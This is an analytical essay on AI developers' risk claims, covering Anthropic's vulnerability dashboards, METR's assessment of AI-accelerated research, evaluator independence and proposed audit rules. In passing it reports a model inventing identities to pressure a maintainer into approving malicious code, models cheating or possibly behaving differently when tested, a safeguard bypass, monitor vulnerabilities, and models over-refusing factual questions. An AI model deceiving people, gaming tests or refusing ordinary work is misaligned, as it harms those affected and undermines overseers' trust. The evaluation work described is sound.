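Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled, with only 15 more in two months, but the dashboard shows 208 more over the same period. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic (2026) counts a reported flaw as fixed if maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. About 400 of the flaws that Garrity counted as reported but not fixed therefore probably already had a patch.

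Many of the reports were also new. The number awaiting a fix more than doubled between the two reviews, so maintainers had probably received over half of them less than 90 days earlier, the usual wait before publication. Even so, the dashboard's figure means maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

Garrity took the surge in duplicates to mean that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company itself had listed twice. The duplicates are still embarrassing, because they mean Anthropic had been overcounting its reports. It lowered some of its totals in November as a result.

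Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are valid covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The valid findings include real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic also hired the firms, and pollution auditors in Gujarat were more lenient when the factory chose them, so the maintainers' verdicts deserve more weight than the firms'.

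The critics have commercial interests as well, and experts without them are hard to find in this market. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement, and his own publication runs a small AI service that looks for flaws.

The low number of fixes mostly reflects that Anthropic can find flaws much faster than volunteers can patch them, as the company itself says. In May, some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Finding a flaw is the diagnosis and patching it is the treatment, so a low number of fixes is not evidence of overtreatment.

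### What Anthropic gained, and what the warnings cost

Anthropic had plenty to gain from the warnings. About three weeks after its May update, it was selling a highly publicised model to everyone and had also launched Claude Security, which scans business customers' software and suggests fixes. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Little of that growth can have come from Mythos, which the company had only just announced. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many later sales the warnings produced.

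The restriction also meant that Anthropic went without public sales of its best model for two months, though a company short of computing capacity loses less by waiting. Capacity was so tight in June that Anthropic planned to remove Fable from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, which it said would lose it some goodwill. Thompson suspects that Anthropic will eventually find the data too valuable not to train on, although it has promised not to.

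Anthropic's biggest setback came on June 12, three days after the launch of Fable, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30 and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

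Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Thompson reports that the discovery apparently came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor.

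Anthropic's warnings probably made the government less willing to accept these reassurances. A company that has spent two months explaining how dangerous a model is will struggle to persuade officials that a flaw in its safeguards is minor. In this respect the warnings hurt Anthropic, which counts against the idea that they were purely a sales pitch.

The order's harm to Anthropic is limited evidence that the company did not exaggerate, because Anthropic may not have seen the order coming, and an unexpected loss cannot deter anyone from exaggerating. The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company loses less from restrictions if its rivals face them as well.

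The June order also raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Before the launch, outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and found none. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The public release came soon after the warning, which could mean the warning was exaggerated, the release was hasty, or the safeguards improved quickly, but we cannot tell which from the dates alone.

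### Did buyers get more than they needed?

Anthropic did not charge the open-source maintainers in Garrity's review for the reports it sent them, and in October it launched a free, opt-in scanning service. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had by then found over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had checked only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

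Free reports can still take a lot of time to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and he was undecided on the other nine. If each of the 25 settled reports took three hours to check, his project spent 75 hours finding six minor flaws. This is wasteful, but Anthropic did not earn anything from it directly, so it is a poor example of overtreatment for profit.

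The partners in Project Glasswing are closer to the buyers in the models, and they seem to have benefited. By May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But Anthropic reported these results, and outsiders cannot see most of what partners fix in their own software.

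It is harder to say whether a cheaper model would have been enough. In Claude Security's first three weeks, business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic says public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A public model may therefore be enough for a small company, but a bank or browser maker might need a stronger one. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos finds many more flaws, but the comparison involves different versions of Firefox and perhaps different amounts of effort.

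Anthropic admits that ordinary Fable users got more safeguards than they needed. It made the filters strict so that it could release the model sooner, and for a time they sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had little to gain from annoying these customers, so its explanation that it was being cautious is believable.

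One safeguard looks more suspicious. Thompson reports that Anthropic at first made Fable less useful to people developing advanced language models. Unlike users whose questions went to Opus, these customers would not have known they were getting a worse service. The company wrote that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, but those developers were also its competitors. It estimated that the measure would affect 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later agreed to send these customers' requests to Opus instead and to tell them.

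This small episode fits the credence-goods models better than the April warning does. The seller chose a safeguard that also helped its own business, and the buyer could not tell which service he had received. The episode does not prove a bad motive, since Anthropic had raised the same worry about other developers in February, before Fable existed.

### Data that could settle it

An honest developer with a dangerous model might issue a warning, restrict access and sell protection, but so might a dishonest developer with an ordinary model. The case therefore cannot show whether Anthropic's commercial interest influenced its diagnosis. It is also weak evidence about other developers, because Anthropic has unusually strong views on AI risk and may be quicker to warn than they are, regardless of what it sells.

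A fair test of overtreatment would give Mythos, a cheaper Claude model and a competitor's model the same software and budget. Maintainers would judge the flaws without knowing which model had found them. Most buyers would not need Mythos if the cheaper models found nearly all the serious flaws, but its higher price might be worth paying if they missed many.

Figures on what each Glasswing partner spent after its free credits ran out would also help. A partner that keeps paying probably finds the model useful, but it may be paying out of fear, so the figures should also include how many serious flaws each partner fixed.

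To find out whether sales influence diagnosis, researchers would need risk ratings for many models from several developers, and ratings of the same models from a body such as the AI Security Institute. They could then check whether a developer starts to overrate cyber risks after it begins selling security products. Anthropic's records from before April 7 could also help, especially if they show what its testers concluded before anyone discussed prices or publicity.

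## What outside evaluators found in developers' own risk assessments

A developer's risk rating is easier to judge when somebody else has assessed the same model. Some of the best-documented outside assessments concerning Anthropic come from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR mostly agrees with Anthropic about how large the risk is, but not about how well the company has supported its conclusions.

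### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A model that helps build its successor leaves outsiders less time to notice a danger before the next model arrives, so Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 wording says that to meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

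Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work with Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR also saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

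Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. The internal models' scores made that explanation hard to defend.

METR's main public measure is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. It compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

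| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate much further, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous, and its conclusion applies only to "well-specified" tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

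METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is compatible with overall progress only doubling. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, because training compute contributes the rest. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, it would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

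Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

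### What the August risk report understated

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one indicator in the private version.

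METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. The two disagreed about the early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models might already have crossed.

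The credence-goods models predict errors in this direction when a developer pays for its own safeguards. A public statement that the pace had reached two would have led people to ask whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, so a fact-checker who saw only the public version would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's motive for leaving out the figure is less clear. It gave METR the private version, which a company determined to hide the figure would be unlikely to do. It was also preparing to sell shares, and some investors would have welcomed news of faster progress. Confidentiality explains why Anthropic left out the underlying data, but not why it didn't write "about two".

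METR's doubling does not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase on Anthropic's. Cotra nevertheless reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

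METR (2026) had also criticised the section on automated research in the previous risk report, from February. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", that the survey was small and its questions coarse, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

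In both cases, the outside evaluators agreed with the developer's final risk rating. Their reviews were more useful for finding weak reasoning, which could matter more when a future model is closer to being dangerous.

### Governments and rivals as second testers

Government testers have mostly looked for weaknesses in safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

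According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Testing a capable agent well may require realistic conditions, which can put outsiders at risk.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and also found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the working system, but METR has not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they are fixed.

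In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at prioritizing correctly among conflicting instructions but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on some factual tests, which meant fewer errors but made the models less useful.

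A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also knows that the other company will test its models in return, which may encourage both to soften their criticism. The two companies published criticisms as well as praise, so the tests were still of some use. But they tested models that were already on sale, too late to influence the decision to release them.

### Safeguards added without proof of danger

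In 2025 several developers added safeguards before they had proof of danger, which they would not have done if they always played down danger to save money. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters against weapons misuse and tighter security against theft of the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

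In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer. Google found that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed more tests to tell whether the model had reached the full threshold, and added safeguards in the meantime.

These decisions are evidence that developers don't always understate risks when they have to pay for the safeguards. They are weaker evidence that developers would accept an expensive safeguard, such as a long delay. Filters add running costs and annoy some customers, but both companies could still release their models.

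The filters may also have been unnecessary, since an imprecise test can lead even an honest developer to choose the stronger safeguard. To distinguish this caution from overtreatment, an independent tester would have to estimate how much the models helped novices.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Customers had no reason to report a filter that let too much through. Because of the gap, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

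In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had written for themselves against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

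These scores measure documents, so a company with a vague framework would score badly however careful it was, and a detailed framework might earn a careless company a good score. The scores are still relevant to the precautionary cases, in which Anthropic and Google decided how uncertain they had to be before adding a safeguard. There was no numerical risk limit that an outsider could have used to check whether they had decided correctly.

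### How an AI second opinion can fail

An outside evaluator sees only the internal data that the developer agrees to share. Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving capabilities. The developer could therefore narrow the assessment after it had begun, though the change isn't evidence of a bad result, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this question.

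Redactions seem to be worst where the evidence has commercial value. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the work but removed nothing. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers' internal AI agents, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Evidence about how quickly a company is improving its models seems more likely to be redacted, because it may also help a competitor improve theirs.

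Outside evaluators' tests are short. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their own review relatively lightweight. Time matters even more when testing a filter. Suppose a team needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. It has only an 18% chance of finding one in 20 hours, but an 86% chance in 200 hours. A short test is therefore useful if it finds a weakness, but gives little reassurance if it finds nothing.

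**Evaluators may share blind spots.** If two testers each miss 30% of dangerous abilities and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of the abilities escape both. But if the method they share cannot detect 20% of these abilities, and each tester independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30%, and about 21% escape both. Adding more testers who use the same method could not reduce this below 20%.

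Evaluators probably share some methods because few organisations can do this work. METR partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and has piloted risk assessments with five large developers. This spreads good methods but makes agreement among these bodies less informative. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has called for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a test can expose carelessness or cheating, but finding a blind spot in the method requires a different test.

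Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Other laboratories running the same test would have passed the same cars, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which could mislead several honest evaluators, perhaps without anybody having designed it to.

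Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose if the developer lets them read its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not doing this. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. This evidence is better than test scores alone, but part of the reassurance came from the company under review.

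### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because of personal ties. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

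Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens that would cost it a great deal to buy. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement. Gyges rejects Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

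Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with other outside evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. More evaluators would reduce the dependence on one group of friends, but Accenture also works with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses, a conflict of interest that METR does not have.

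METR manages some of its conflicts of interest by disclosing them. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which comes close to conceding Gyges's point about goodwill.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its least convenient findings about Anthropic. METR then announced, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, that the company's public report had understated an important risk indicator. This is good evidence that METR can criticise its host, since a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. It does not show that METR could find something the host wanted to hide, because METR discovered the understatement by comparing the public report with a franker private version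 that Anthropic had given it. After reviewing Anthropic's first pilot report in 2025, METR had acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

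## Rules for independent verification of AI developers

METR assessed Anthropic because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. A bill in the US Congress would make outside checks less dependent on the developer's goodwill. The European Union's code of practice and an accord that six companies signed at the White House also call for outside checks. All three let the developer choose who checks it.

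### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill has three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23.

The bill would create two outside checks. One is a yearly compliance audit for any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor assesses whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework could easily pass.

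The other check asks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a licence from the Commerce Department. The assessment covers models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could not escape it by postponing a release. It would work like this:

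1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The report sets out any weaknesses and the corrections needed.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them.
4. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
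5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the report with sensitive passages removed.

If an IVO learns that its earlier findings no longer hold, it must file a new report within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

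Sending the report to both parties at once is valuable because a developer that saw it first could press for changes, or replace the IVO before anyone else knew what it had found. Had the bill applied to METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could still have removed trade secrets from the public version, but officials could have read the whole report and reviewed any redaction they thought excessive.

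The standard that the IVO applies can let a developer omit a worthwhile safeguard. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth 500 and an expected harm of 100, and a safeguard costing 4 would prevent all the harm. The model passes without the safeguard because 500 is more than 100. Even an honest IVO could therefore approve the kind of undertreatment that the credence-goods models predict. A better test would be whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

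The standard also leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% expects $50 billion of harm and passes the model, while one that puts it at 3% expects $150 billion and fails it. Both IVOs could be honest, but a developer that knew their views would hire the more optimistic one.

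The department could revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO would keep the licence if it had spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This rewards strictness, perhaps too much, since an IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of. But an IVO also has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the developer as a client. Leniency seems the greater danger, since contracts come up for renewal regularly and discovered failures may be rare.

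### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, developers run their own tests on models that could pose large-scale risks and also have independent evaluators test them. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security.

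One of the two exemptions from outside evaluation applies to a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been evaluated. The developer makes this comparison itself, at least initially, so the exemption depends partly on the self-assessment that an outsider was supposed to check.

The other is that the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible concession to the shortage of evaluators, but it leaves a developer that would prefer not to be tested with little reason to search hard.

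The code is stronger on second opinions. After a release, the developer gives a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and promises not to retaliate against those who test it in good faith. The EU's AI Office receives the developer's report and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also has the legal power to run its own evaluations or appoint experts to run them.

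### The White House accord and its December deadline

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, on September 29, 2026. It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

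- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Its text leaves room for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

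The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditor to finish.

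The other dates make an early audit unlikely. By December 31 the companies only have to announce a plan for their technical controls, and they have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor who starts on January 1 could therefore have no standards to audit against for a month. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by January 31 as well, so the committee may meet before the auditor has any findings.

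The December wording also describes a different job. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, but to "monitor model safety" could mean watching the models themselves. A company could satisfy the December sentence by buying a monitoring service, and the seller would then be supplying a safeguard. The sentence also does not repeat the word "independent", although the accord still calls for an independent auditor.

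### Who chooses, who pays and who finds out

The table compares the rules on five points. The bill has two columns because its two checks differ.

| | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier? | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, subject to required qualifications | The developer |
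| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | Apparently the developer; IVOs must report their funding | Not specified | Not specified, though the developer does the hiring |
| May the verifier also sell advice or safeguards? | No express ban, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Left to future conflict-of-interest rules | No express ban, but the evaluator must be independent | Not addressed |
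| Who re-checks the work? | Nobody routinely | The Commerce Department may order another assessment | The AI Office may run its own tests, and other evaluators get access after release | No outside body |
| Who sees the result? | The department, and the public with redactions | The department in full, and the public with redactions | The AI Office, and the public in summary where needed | The board committee |

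The bill is the only text that explicitly addresses pay. It bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the findings, but its section on IVOs has no such rule, even though IVOs make the more important judgement. The Commerce Department could fill this gap in the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires it to write within 180 days.

Even an auditor on a fixed fee wants the client to renew its contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 1 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for four more years. If a critical report adds a 50% chance of losing the client, it reduces the auditor's expected profit by 2. If a regulator re-checked one audit in five and always caught a false report, the penalty would have to be more than 10 to outweigh that loss. If someone other than the client assigned the auditor for a fixed term, a critical report would not reduce the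 auditor's profit from that client, so even a small penalty would be enough.

The bill allows the department to have an assessment repeated but does not require it to. Officials might use this power only in emergencies. An IVO would have more reason to be careful if it knew that a fixed share of its assessments, chosen at random, would be repeated, preferably by another IVO.

The accord differs most from the others on who sees the result. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg telling reporters that the companies' boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". A board can act on a bad report, and has reason to if shareholders might lose money. But directors owe their duties to the company, and a weak safeguard may endanger people who have no connection to the company. The accord gives outsiders no right to learn that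 an auditor found a problem.

### Auditors who ask for stricter rules on auditors

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, head of the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two developers could therefore meet this requirement with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was checking. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never looked at the main risks, and customers might still read the favourable report as approval of the whole system.

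Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent reviews of the auditors' own work and, where appropriate, accreditation. She works for Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she is recommending more of what her firm supplies. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. He argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who skimp.

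The firms' interest does not weaken the criticism much, because anyone can check it against a one-page text. Undercutting is also a real problem, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors showed. The firms' interest is a better reason for caution about the remedy, accreditation. Accreditation would keep out some incompetent firms, but it would also keep out competent newcomers, and it would not stop an accredited auditor from trying to please the client who pays it. Desai herself warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford expensive assurance.

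### Proposals that go further

**Assurance levels.** An audit can be a week of testing or a year of work inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose four levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

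Such labels would have helped readers of METR's reports. METR detected Anthropic's understatement with the help of a private report that Anthropic had shared, and a label would have made this obvious to someone who read only the headline.

Labels could also mislead readers. A higher level means that the auditor had more access and time, but a team with weak methods could spend a year inside a company and still miss a dangerous ability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Nobody has yet tested whether audits at higher levels find more problems.

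A proposal published through the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 would create a clearinghouse, which in general is an intermediary between two sides of a market. One between developers and assessors could choose the assessor, pass on the fee and record which assessors' findings later proved right. Choosing the assessor matters most, because a clearinghouse that only kept a list of approved firms would let the developer pick the most lenient one, much as the FRONTIER Act's licensing would.

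A developer may learn that an assessor missed a weakness, but has no reason to tell other developers. If the clearinghouse collected such cases across the industry, it could send less work to assessors who missed many weaknesses. It would need results from several developers over several years, because a single miss may be bad luck.

Under pooled funding, large developers pay the full cost of assessments into a common fund, and a third party uses it to hire the assessors. No developer can then withhold the fee for an unwelcome report. The fund could also pay for shared tools that no single assessor could afford.

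Paying assessors from a pooled fund also carries risks. If the developers ran the fund together, they might all prefer a lenient assessor, who would then be lenient to the entire industry. If contributions were voluntary, the largest developer could threaten to leave. An assessor paid for each test has a reason to recommend more tests than necessary, which is overtreatment at the diagnosis stage. A fixed fee for each assessment avoids this, but then somebody has to check that the assessor did the work.

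### Too few people who can do the work

The main objection to strict independence is that most people who know how to test a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer, and many of the others could sell their services to developers. A rule that excluded both groups might leave nobody competent to do the verification.

The wording of the rule can greatly change how many people are eligible to assess developers. Suppose 200 people can lead this work, of whom 120 recently worked for one of six developers, 20 at each, and another 50 sell services to developers. A rule that excludes both groups leaves 30 people. If each assessment occupies five people all year, assessing all six developers takes all 30, and nobody is left to give a second opinion.

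Now suppose the rule excludes people who sell to developers, but excludes former employees only from assessments of their old employer. Each developer then has 130 eligible people instead of 30. Many of them worked for its competitors, so the developer would need firm guarantees that they would not pass its secrets to a rival. They might also judge their old employer's competitor harshly, although a second assessor could catch that more easily than a weakness everyone had missed.

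The FRONTIER Act leans towards the stricter wording by requiring an IVO to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Read literally, this could exclude any firm that relies on developers' assessment fees for its income, which the sponsors presumably do not intend. The department's rules would have to define which kinds of dependence matter.

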